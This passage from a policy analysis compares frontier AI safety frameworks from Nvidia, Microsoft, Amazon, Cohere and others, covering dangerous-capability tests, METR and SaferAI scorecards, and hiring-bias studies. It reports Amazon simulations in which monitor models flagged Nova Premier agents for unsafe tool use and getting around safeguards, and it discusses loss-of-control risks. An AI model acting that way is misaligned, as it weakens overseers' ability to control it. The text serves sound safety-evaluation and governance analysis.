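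Nvidia also does not give a residual score above which it would refuse to release a model. It links each MR level to a "maximum permissible harm" but does not quantify that harm. Separate risk-management teams have the authority to intervene in development schedules and launch decisions, and Nvidia mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". As a last resort, it would consider withdrawing a model from the market or deleting it. But Nvidia does not state the conditions that would trigger any of these measures, which are the part of an if-then commitment that outsiders can check.

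### Why anyone would want a common scale

Engineers trade harms off against each other whether or not they have a scale for comparing them. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an example. The company, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, gave extra safety training to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model from Nvidia's main family of language models. It then measured the results on FORTRESS, its own set of 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless requests that look similar.

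With the model's reasoning switched on, the first stage of training cut its score on the dangerous requests from 25.8 to 20.8 (lower is better) without adding refusals. Later stages cut the score further, to 15.3, but the score for refusing harmless requests rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Whether the engineers should have stopped after the first stage depends on how much worse it is to help with an attack than to turn away a student with a chemistry question. Anyone who picks a stopping point makes that judgment, even if they never write it down. A scale would at least let their colleagues see the judgment and challenge it.

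A common scale might also help ordinary harms get more attention. Simkin and colleagues point out that engineers already have very mature methods for assessing safety and security risks, and that the difficulty is in adapting these to other principles so that the risks are "directly comparable". If developers score security hazards but only state good intentions about discrimination, they will probably favor security when the two compete for limited testing time. Nvidia notes that thorough tests of frontier models can take a lot of computing power, so it accepts 50% confidence in a quick assessment during development and aims for 95–99% in the figures it publishes with a model.

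This is a good argument for a common scale, but Nvidia's formula is a poor example of one because it doesn't measure the amount of harm. To make useful trade-offs, engineers need to know how much harm they are accepting for how much benefit.

Adding a term for the number of victims would help, but I doubt that it would be enough for catastrophic risks.

A score lets a strong result in one area offset a weak one in another, and Nvidia asks its engineers to document such trade-offs. An if-then commitment is meant to rule out trade-offs for some outcomes, so a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen would not get an exception for scoring better on bias. Nvidia uses only a common scale, although a company could use one for most harms and set fixed limits for a few.

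### What the proposed tests can show

Nvidia's list of benchmarks is uneven. The company admits that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks and says developers may have to repurpose or combine existing ones.

Nvidia proposes testing for discrimination with the BBQ and BOLD benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when answering questions about people in short scenarios, many of which don't contain enough information for an answer. BOLD, which Cohere also uses, tests for bias in how the model continues a piece of text. Both can reveal prejudice in a general-purpose model, but they don't measure how many applicants a particular hiring tool would wrongly reject, which is what would make the discrimination "at-scale".

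Scale AI has since built something closer to that. It wrote 260 requests to profile people, such as asking a model to flag which job candidates are probably foreign-born, and paired each with a lawful version of the same task. Another Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, declined 8% of the profiling requests at first and 59% after extra training, and it still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. The test also changes a name or a school in an otherwise identical file to check whether the model's decision changes. It is much more informative about hiring than BBQ, but it still doesn't count victims.

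For manipulation, Nvidia mainly proposes TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. A model that does badly on it will mislead its users by accident. But disinformation is deliberate, and a model with a perfect score could still write good propaganda on request. Knowing what is true might even help it do so. Nvidia also lists FEVER, which tests whether a system can check claims against evidence, and GLUE, an older set of language-comprehension tests that has very little to do with truthfulness. None of the three measures whether a model can change people's minds.

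WMDP is the only test on the list that researchers designed with weapons in mind. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security serve as a proxy for knowledge that would help an attacker. A very low score is somewhat reassuring, provided it reflects the model's full ability. A high score is harder to interpret because knowing the right answer is different from getting an experiment to work. The troubleshooting tests that OpenAI ran on Astra come closer to measuring that practical skill. Unlike OpenAI, Nvidia does not name a score that would change what it does next.

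MoleculeNet is a collection of datasets for predicting the properties of molecules, including whether they are toxic. Nvidia suggests that developers could repurpose it to test whether a model can generate toxic compounds. Prediction and generation are different abilities, but they are related because someone searching for a poison could generate thousands of candidates and use a good predictor to pick out the most toxic. A repurposed test could therefore measure one step towards a chemical weapon, but not the ability to make the compound or disperse it. Nvidia also suggests adapting MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, to look for malicious code. That is very different from testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network.

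Besides running benchmarks, Nvidia has human testers try to get harmful output from its models and probe each safeguard separately. Before release, Nvidia gives the highest priority to Garak, an open-source scanner it supports, which automatically tries a large collection of known attacks. Both methods are good at finding ways around a model's safeguards but less useful for measuring how much damage the model could do once someone gets past them.

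### Is Nvidia building frontier models?

Simkin and colleagues state that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". They define a frontier model as a general-purpose one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". The Seoul definition uses "match or exceed". Because Nvidia's definition omits "match", a model that only equals the world's best is not a frontier model. Even the world's best model stops qualifying once it is released, because it is then one of the existing models it would have to exceed. Most of the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell would therefore not qualify.

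Several of Nvidia's strongest precautions apply only to frontier models, so Nvidia won't have to take them unless it has one. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia will at first let only essential staff access its weights. It will also limit people's ability to retrain frontier models in its customisation software without safeguards. And it plans to test frontier models against "extreme but plausible scenarios", because they may carry speculative risks that don't appear in any incident database. In planning for such risks, Nvidia is more forward-looking than Cohere.

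The preliminary assessment instead equates frontier models with MR5, and it assigns a model to that category if it has "a wide variety of undefined capabilities" or very high autonomy, whether or not it outperforms every rival. A large general-purpose language model would seem to qualify even if it were a year behind the leaders, so it could count as a frontier model under the table but not under the definition.

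This matters more now than it did in August 2025, because Nvidia has since released the Nemotron 3 family of language models: Nano in December 2025, Super in March 2026 and Ultra in June. Ultra has about 550 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses about 55 billion of them at a time. On its model card, Nvidia (2026) recommends Ultra for "frontier reasoning" and complex work by AI agents. Anyone can download the weights, and Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the family, advertises training recipes and software for adapting the models.

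In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of eight AI companies that would help it build "open frontier models". One member, Mistral AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and is developing the coalition's first model with Nvidia. That model will be the basis for Nemotron 4. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, describes the goal as challenging the top open models worldwide. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia said the first of the new models, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027 with "frontier accuracy" on tasks for agents.

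Some of this is marketing, and the available scores are more modest. According to TechBriefly's *new nvidia ai model reaches record 478 tokens per second* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Nemotron 3 Super 36 points for overall intelligence in March, when the leading models from OpenAI and Google each had 57. Ultra is bigger, but *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits it with putting an American developer "back in the mix" among open models, where Chinese ones had been ahead. Nvidia itself says its case for Nemotron is economic and that it doesn't claim to top a leaderboard. When it launched the family in December 2025, Nvidia described customers sending some tasks to "frontier-level models" and others to Nemotron, which suggests that it didn't consider Nemotron frontier-level.

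The statement that Nvidia isn't developing frontier models is probably still true under Nvidia's own definition, and would probably remain so even if Nemotron 4 became the best open model, as long as some closed model was better. That makes it a weak reason for holding back the extra precautions, because whether a model can help with a weapon depends on what that model can do, not on whether a rival's model is more capable.

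Nvidia promised to review the framework regularly, but it doesn't appear to have published a newer version since August 2025. In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance on the risks that businesses take on when they use open-weight models. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a set of tests released with the guidance, which groups the risks into categories and has tests for each. This suits harms as different as profiling and weapons better than a single formula does, because each harm can have its own test. But Nvidia presents Model Risk Bench as a tool for the enterprises that deploy models, while the Seoul commitments, which Nvidia joined after the summit, concern what the developer itself does.

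## How IBM, Samsung, Naver, Microsoft and Amazon place ordinary harms

Cohere wrote about ordinary harms instead of catastrophic ones, and Nvidia scored the two together. Microsoft and Amazon each have a frontier framework for a few catastrophic dangers and deal with bias, privacy and similar harms in a separate programme. Like Cohere, both sell AI to hospitals, banks and public agencies, so they are a good test of whether having business customers justifies leaving out catastrophic risks.

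The other three companies are harder to place. IBM answered the Seoul promise with an account of its existing AI governance, and Samsung with a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's list of twelve published frontier safety policies includes neither. A lack of capability thresholds wouldn't by itself have kept them off the list, because METR includes the frameworks from Cohere, Nvidia and Naver despite finding no such thresholds in them. Perhaps METR doesn't regard a general governance programme or a device framework as a policy on frontier models.

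Naver, a South Korean internet company, did keep catastrophic risks in its framework. METR lists these as loss of control and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. It also finds a schedule for testing models and conditions for stopping a deployment, but none for stopping development. Since Naver has no capability thresholds, it must base a decision to stop on something else, such as a judgement about how people will use the system. Naver can therefore treat a weapons risk differently in a search engine and a laboratory tool, but outsiders would find it hard to predict what would make it stop a deployment.

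### Microsoft's separate programmes

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's later document, is in its second version. The first, from February 2025, tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, which includes automated AI research. A year later Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. Microsoft is still working out how to test for these two risks and has set no thresholds for them.

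For the original three, Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical. A model is medium for CBRN if it gives some help to someone with a relevant PhD who wants to develop a known weapon. It is high if it gives meaningful help to someone with, say, a science degree who wants to develop and deliver one. Microsoft won't release a model rated high or critical until safeguards have brought it down to medium or low. If safeguards can't do that, Microsoft promises to pause development as well as deployment.

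Microsoft's framework leaves bias and other "more culturally contextual risks" to the company's broader governance programme, on the grounds that they vary with the use of a model and with local laws and norms. This distinction is sensible, because a nerve agent is equally deadly in every country, while whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully depends on the employer, the job and the jurisdiction. The framework mentions bias once, as an example of a residual risk that Microsoft should describe in the documentation it gives customers. Microsoft expects the businesses that build on a model to do further testing for bias.

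Most of Microsoft's work on ordinary harms falls under its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for all its AI products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a catalogue of dozens of risks, including privacy and psychosocial ones, as well as tests for qualities such as the fair representation of people. Higher-stakes products go through a "Sensitive Uses" review. One trigger is a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, which would presumably cover the résumé tool in Cohere's table.

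Microsoft reviewed more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. These reviews resemble the way Cohere wants to judge harms in context. Microsoft reviews each product separately, once its intended use is known.

Microsoft keeps the Standard and the framework in separate documents, but it designed the latest version of the Standard so that a team following its rules for frontier models also meets the framework's requirements. A frontier model therefore has to satisfy both, and a good result on bias can't make up for a bad one on weapons, although it could on Nvidia's scale.

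But under this split, if many employers build hiring tools on the same slightly biased model, each may find too little bias in its own tool to worry about, and it isn't clear who would add up the total harm. Nvidia at least lists discrimination at scale as a hazard.

### Amazon's three thresholds

Amazon restricts its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) to severe risks that are "unique to frontier AI models as they scale". It has one critical threshold in each of three domains:

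- CBRN weapons: the model can guide a non-expert well enough that they could reliably produce and deploy a weapon, beyond what public research and tools allow.
- Offensive cyber operations: the model enables a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks that exploit them.
- Automated AI research: the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

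Amazon presents the framework as a complement to its broader responsible-AI practices, which cover eight "dimensions" of risk. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme under which AI developers describe their practices, Amazon likewise describes attempts to provoke failures of privacy, fairness and veracity separately from its specialist CBRN testing.

Amazon's choice of domains is conventional. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Amazon and Microsoft both work with the Forum, an industry body, so their agreement is only weak evidence that these are the right domains.

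If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon won't deploy it without adequate safeguards. METR finds no equivalent condition for halting development, although the Seoul promise covers development too. Amazon has only one threshold per domain and sets it very high. A model could give an attacker substantial help and still fall below the threshold because it doesn't make the attack reliable.

### Testing Nova Premier

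In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues assessed Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, in all three domains. They used automated benchmarks, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and outside reviews by Nemesys Insights for CBRN and METR for automated research. They concluded that the model was safe for public release.

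The biology results are less reassuring than that verdict. Nemesys wrote 120 prompts about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts independently scored each answer. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it definitely should not answer. Amazon reports this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that the experts put about 72 prompts in that category. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

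Nemesys concluded that the model routinely displayed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. The verdict is consistent with Amazon's framework, because good answers alone don't enable a non-expert to produce a weapon reliably. But Nemesys only graded the model's answers, so the test couldn't show how much they help. Uplift studies measure that, and Amazon's framework describes them as controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't.

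Nova Premier showed more cybersecurity knowledge than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did no better on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find hidden text. Amazon's security staff also tried to get the model to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They judged the model within the threshold, largely because it deflected the requests or its content filters intervened.

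That reasoning confuses a model's capabilities with the effectiveness of its safeguards. Amazon's framework calls for a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the limits of what a model can do, and then a separate evaluation of its safeguards. In one of the capture-the-flag challenges, the filters blocked Nova Premier before it finished its attack, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could have succeeded. METR noticed that filters were also running during some of the research tests, and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem on Astra's biology tests by counting refusals as correct answers.

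On automated research, METR reviewed transcripts of Nova Premier attempting six machine-learning engineering tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. This is convincing evidence that the model couldn't replace human researchers.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research goal, while other models monitored them for behaviour such as using tools unsafely or getting around safeguards. The monitoring models flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents, compared with 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents. Krishna and colleagues attribute the rise to the newer model's more complex interactions and say none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. However, Amazon's framework has no category for loss of control, so none of its three thresholds covers an AI system that disregards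 its constraints.

### What the later evaluation found

In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, reported on a newer reasoning model. Their benchmark results allow a comparison across three Nova models:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
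| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Correcting real biology protocols (BioLP-bench) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges solved without guidance, out of 40 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges solved with guidance, out of 40 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

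OpenAI used the same virology test on Astra, with a threshold of 31%. Two of the Nova models score just below that. The comparison is rough because Amazon doesn't explain how it counted refusals, and a model's score could understate its knowledge if it refused some questions. Amazon doesn't give a score on any of these tests that it would treat as crossing a threshold.

Amazon describes the cybersecurity gain as 7.5%, but that is a difference in percentage points. Nova 2.0 Lite solved twice as many challenges as the earlier models with guidance, and four times as many without guidance. The numbers are small and most of the gains were on easy challenges, so Amazon's conclusion that the model was below the threshold is still reasonable. In more realistic tests on simulated company networks, the model gave only marginal help, mainly with cloud security.

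The CBRN testing improved the most. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and found Nova 2.0 Lite below the overall threshold. But the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' plans for radiological attacks. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and added monitoring on those topics.

This is a good response, and Amazon's framework didn't strictly require it, because the model hadn't reached the threshold. The same finding might have counted as high on Microsoft's scale, depending on the participants' skill and how much of an attack the help covered. A high rating would have made further safeguards compulsory. Krishna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model "does not enable material uplift for weaponization", which is hard to reconcile with the radiological result. They should have said that the uplift fell short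 of Amazon's threshold.

METR again agreed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research. METR checked Amazon's reasoning and evidence but didn't run the tests itself. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon, along with information that helped it rule out a serious underestimate of the model's abilities.

Amazon's fix for the radiological problem also depends on Amazon running the model. On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo with open weights, so anyone who downloads it can run it without the filters. If Ergo gave the same kind of radiological help as Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon would have to change the model itself to prevent it, and a determined user could try to undo the change.

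### Business customers, stronger models and bigger budgets

Cohere rates malicious use as unlikely because enterprises control what their staff do with its models. Microsoft's and Amazon's business customers control their staff too, but both companies still have thresholds for weapons.

Microsoft also takes context into account, but only after testing what a model can do. It then considers safeguards in the surrounding system, social and institutional factors, and how much the model adds to tools already available, including open-weight models. If Cohere did the same, it could still conclude that a dangerous skill poses little risk inside a bank, but it would know that the skill existed and could reassess the risk before selling the model to the public or publishing its weights.

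Microsoft and Amazon also serve consumers. Microsoft puts its models in products such as Bing Image Creator, and a company with millions of anonymous users has more reason to worry about misuse. This explains some of the difference from Cohere, but it doesn't justify Cohere's position, because Cohere's models reach the public too.

A more serious reply is that Microsoft and Amazon have stronger models. At the end of 2026, Amazon's model is clearly stronger than Nvidia's, at least in software. In Amazon's comparison, its Ergo model scores 74.2% on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 3.7%. The gap is much smaller on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, where Ergo scores 86.2 and Ultra 78.7. A company has less reason to fear that its model will help with a sophisticated cyberattack if the model can barely do the coding tasks.

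But Amazon didn't wait for Ergo before publishing its thresholds in early 2025. Nova Premier later solved just one of the 40 security challenges without guidance. Because Amazon tested for catastrophic abilities while its models were weak, it could show that they lacked them. Weakness in one area also didn't reliably predict weakness in another. Nova 2.0 Lite was mediocre at hacking and very poor at doing an AI researcher's work, but it still improved people's plans for a radiological attack. Neither its coding scores nor the fact that Amazon sells to businesses would have revealed this.

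Many smaller developers probably could not afford a study with nearly 800 participants, and it would be unreasonable to expect one for every model. The benchmarks in the table are much cheaper, and Nemesys's earlier exercise needed only 120 prompts and three experts to mark each answer. Microsoft saves money by first screening its most advanced models on general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, then running the expensive CBRN and cyber assessments only on those that do well. A smaller company could copy that approach, although a general screen might miss a model that is strong only in chemistry.

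Writing down a threshold takes almost no work. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has a framework with illustrative danger levels for cyberattacks, automated AI research, AI systems that replicate themselves, and biological weapons. It hadn't built detailed tests for them when it wrote the framework. According to METR, Magic committed to developing those tests before it deployed frontier coding models, so it would have to do most of the work only if its models became good enough to need them.

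## What METR and SaferAI found in the Cohere and Nvidia documents

Two outside groups have compared Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks with the ten others that companies had published by the end of 2025. METR checked which standard parts each framework contains. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026).

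Cohere ranks lowest in both comparisons, perhaps because of its attention to ordinary harms or its lack of if-then commitments. Neither group set out to separate these explanations, but their results make it possible to try.

### METR's nine elements

METR breaks a framework down into nine common elements and quotes the passages in which each company addresses them:

| Element | Cohere | Nvidia | Companies with it, out of 12 |
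|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | No | No | 9 |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No | No | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | No | No | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | No | No | 9 |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | Yes | Yes | 12 |

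Cohere has four elements and Nvidia five, the same number as Naver. Six companies, including Microsoft, have all nine.

Most of the elements missing from the Cohere and Nvidia documents are parts of an if-then commitment: the threshold, the tests that show when a model has reached it, and the promise to halt. Cohere's no-regression rule can hold back a launch, but it doesn't mention dangerous capabilities, which METR uses to define halting conditions.

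Full capability elicitation means trying hard to get a model's best performance on a dangerous task, for example by retraining it not to refuse. Leaving it out matters more for Cohere and Nvidia than for most companies, because anyone who downloads their open weights can do this retraining. One example in OpenAI's policy is that its testers should retrain a model if the company is going to release the weights.

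METR is generous in crediting Nvidia with conditions for halting development, since Nvidia never explains what would make a pause necessary. On a stricter reading, Nvidia would have four elements, the same number as Cohere. The passages quoted for Nvidia's weight security and deployment safeguards also apply only to frontier models, which Nvidia says it isn't developing.

METR intends its comparison as a description and makes no recommendations. It says the two frameworks "emphasize domain-specific risks rather than focusing solely on catastrophic risk". That is a fair description of Nvidia's framework, but it overstates how much Cohere's covers catastrophic risks, which Cohere sets aside.

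METR's list of Cohere's threat models consists of the four harms that Cohere uses as worked examples. METR explains in a footnote that Cohere's framework "focuses on risks to Cohere's enterprise users". This is only partly right, because when a model marks down a job applicant, the main victim is the applicant, who isn't Cohere's customer. Cohere takes this into account in its severity rating.

### SaferAI's scores

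Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria in four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. The dimensions count equally, but the criteria within them have different weights. Each of the twelve companies received a score on every criterion, 780 scores in all, at one of seven levels from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may"). Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

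| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
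| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Anthropic scores highest, at only about a third of the marks. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and a company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would still score 51%. Comparing companies with each other is therefore more useful than comparing them with 100%.

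Small differences in score mean little, however, because the scorers had to make judgments such as whether a passage addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). Some figures also differ between the main tables and the appendix. Microsoft's governance score, for example, is 24% in the main tables and 27% in the appendix. Cohere's and Nvidia's totals and dimension scores match. Nvidia's overall score is too close to the median for the difference to mean much, but Cohere's is well below it.

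The scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks. Cohere's tests for bias in résumé summaries receive no credit because Cohere reported them elsewhere. Google DeepMind scores 11% for governance, compared with Nvidia's 23%. This is partly because Google DeepMind replaced the names of its safety councils with a vaguer phrase, though the councils may be working just as they did before.

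Stelling and colleagues also assess whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. This helps Nvidia, which gets 75% for risk culture, the highest score of any company, for commitments such as safety drills and interviews with engineers. It gets 50% for prioritising severe and probable risks because of a scoring formula they call "sophisticated", though the formula ignores how many people a hazard would harm.

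Stelling and colleagues' summary of Nvidia lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among its strengths and "lacking risk modeling" among its weaknesses. This is probably because Nvidia has a method for scoring hazards but doesn't connect the scores to step-by-step accounts of how the harm would occur.

Cohere does even better than Nvidia on prioritising risks. Its ratings of likelihood and severity earn 75%, the highest score of the twelve, although they mostly concern ordinary harms. The criterion has so little weight that the score adds less than half a percentage point to Cohere's total.

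### Leaving out a risk and explaining why

The checklist for risk coverage consists of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. It doesn't include discrimination, privacy or insecure code. Nvidia gets 25% for coverage, the same as Microsoft and Amazon, and Cohere gets 10%. A bank would learn almost nothing from these scores about how well Cohere manages bias.

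The study doesn't insist that every company cover every catastrophic risk, though. A company can leave one out if it justifies the decision with at least one of the following:

- academic literature or scientific consensus
- its own threat modelling, explained openly
- validation by named outside experts

It gets further credit for stating what would make it start monitoring the risk.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for the reasons they give for their omissions. Cohere scores 10%, as does Nvidia, which leaves out loss of control. Microsoft and Amazon don't explain their omissions and score 0%. Cohere argues its case at some length, but its argument is a general complaint about the state of the research. Stelling and colleagues object that Cohere doesn't explain how it reached its decision "nor what would make it change in the future".

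The second objection is more important. Cohere could believe that research on biological risk is immature and still commit to reconsidering if, for example, a controlled study found that one of its models substantially helped novices. Without a condition like that, outsiders can't tell whether Cohere is waiting for better evidence or has stopped considering the question.

Cohere could also gain a lot of marks by justifying the risks it excludes. A score above 50% for justifying exclusions can satisfy the coverage requirement too, and the two criteria together make up a tenth of the total. If Cohere raised both scores from 10% to 75%, its overall score would rise from 8% to about 14.5% without any new thresholds. One way to do this would be to publish tests showing that its models gave no meaningful help with weapons. No company currently scores more than 50% for its justifications, so this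 would be an achievement, but under the marking scheme, a developer with weak models can still argue that its exclusions are justified.

### Breadth or missing thresholds

Frameworks that cover ordinary harms don't consistently score worse at identifying risks than narrower ones, even though a long list of everyday problems could crowd out the catastrophic ones. Cohere scores only 7%, but so do Naver and Microsoft, and Microsoft's framework leaves out bias and privacy altogether. (The study appears to cover Microsoft's first version, before the company added manipulation and loss of control.) Nvidia scores 14%, higher than Amazon and Magic, whose frameworks are also narrow. OpenAI's narrow framework has the best score, 32%.

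The absence of capability thresholds is a much better predictor of low scores. METR found none at Cohere, Nvidia or Naver, which have the three lowest scores for analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes thresholds. All three get 10% on the criterion of describing thresholds in words, while the other nine companies each get 25% or 50%.

The two groups also agree on capability elicitation. METR found no commitment to it from five companies, and those five were the only ones to get 0% when Stelling and colleagues asked whether testers would try as hard as a real attacker. So both groups found the gaps in the Cohere and Nvidia documents.

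Companies without thresholds predictably score badly on analysis and evaluation, a dimension that rewards thresholds. Naver lacks thresholds too, but it doesn't emphasize ordinary harms as Cohere and Nvidia do. It scores 7% on this dimension, slightly below Nvidia. If including ordinary harms were the main problem, Naver should have done better.

Missing thresholds don't explain all of Cohere's low total, however. Cohere is ten points behind Microsoft overall, and the weights show roughly where the gap comes from:

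- About two points come from analysis and evaluation, which includes the thresholds.
- Another two and a half come from monitoring what models can do, where Microsoft scores 50% and Cohere 0%.
- A little over four come from governance.
- Most of the rest comes from security.

The first two items are parts of an if-then commitment and together account for a bit less than half of the gap. Governance accounts for almost as much. Cohere gets 0% for internal audit, a board committee that oversees risk, and protecting employees who speak up. It could put all of these in place without changing its list of harms or writing any thresholds.

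Thresholds alone aren't enough for a good score either. Magic's framework has thresholds and a narrow list of catastrophic risks, but it scores only 11% overall, five percentage points below Nvidia's. Its scores for safeguards and governance are very low.

None of the twelve companies combines broad coverage of ordinary harms with a full set of capability thresholds, so the scores can't show directly what happens when a company with those thresholds also covers ordinary harms broadly.

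Meta comes closest, because its framework lists widespread economic damage from fraud and scams as a catastrophic outcome. A single scam is an ordinary crime, but Meta describes how a model could make scams catastrophic by automating them from start to finish, from grooming the victim to moving the money, for much less than criminals now charge for such services. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" this if it couldn't mitigate the risk. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 75% for describing the outcomes it won't tolerate, the highest score of any company, and use the fraud outcome as their example.

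G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, does something similar. The second of its four levels of deployment safeguards is meant to stop even a determined user from reliably getting weapons advice, malware, misinformation campaigns or fraud material from a model. G42 ranks third overall with 24%, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Meta's 21% is therefore better evidence that a company can include an everyday kind of misuse and still have thresholds.

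Discrimination would be harder to handle this way because it depends on a model's behaviour, not its abilities. A company would need a different trigger, perhaps a measured error rate combined with the number of people affected.

### A more recent index and a lower bar

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies, which did not include Cohere or Nvidia. Mistral AI, Nvidia's partner on the first model from the Nemotron Coalition, came last, with an F for safety frameworks. The index recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework, whereas Cohere and Nvidia have at least published documents that outsiders can examine.

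The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Anthropic did so in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues finished scoring, so its 34% score applies to an older policy. On this point the leaders have moved closer to Cohere, which scored 0% for its policy on halting development, and Nvidia, which scored 25%.

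The change would barely affect the overall scores. Anthropic scored 50% on its halting policy, a criterion that makes up only about 3% of the total, so a zero there would lower its overall score by less than two points. The Seoul signatories' promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't control therefore has very little influence on a company's rank.

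## Résumé screening, insecure code and data leaks in business use of AI

Discrimination in hiring is the only harm that Cohere rates high for both likelihood and severity, and it rates insecure code nearly as high. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports both concerns, although the bias in newer models often differs from what people expect.

### Bias in hiring

Researchers usually test for hiring bias by giving a model pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way, using about 6,000 real American job postings. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model played a hiring manager and judged 24,024 pairs, deciding separately whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

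GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. In an earlier field experiment, human recruiters at large American companies favoured White names by 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove the old bias first overcorrected and then brought some models close to neutral. Bias against White or male applicants is still discrimination, so employers need to test for bias in both directions.

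The latest models may not treat people differently because of their names, at least in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups. When the models ranked candidates side by side, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic trait did.

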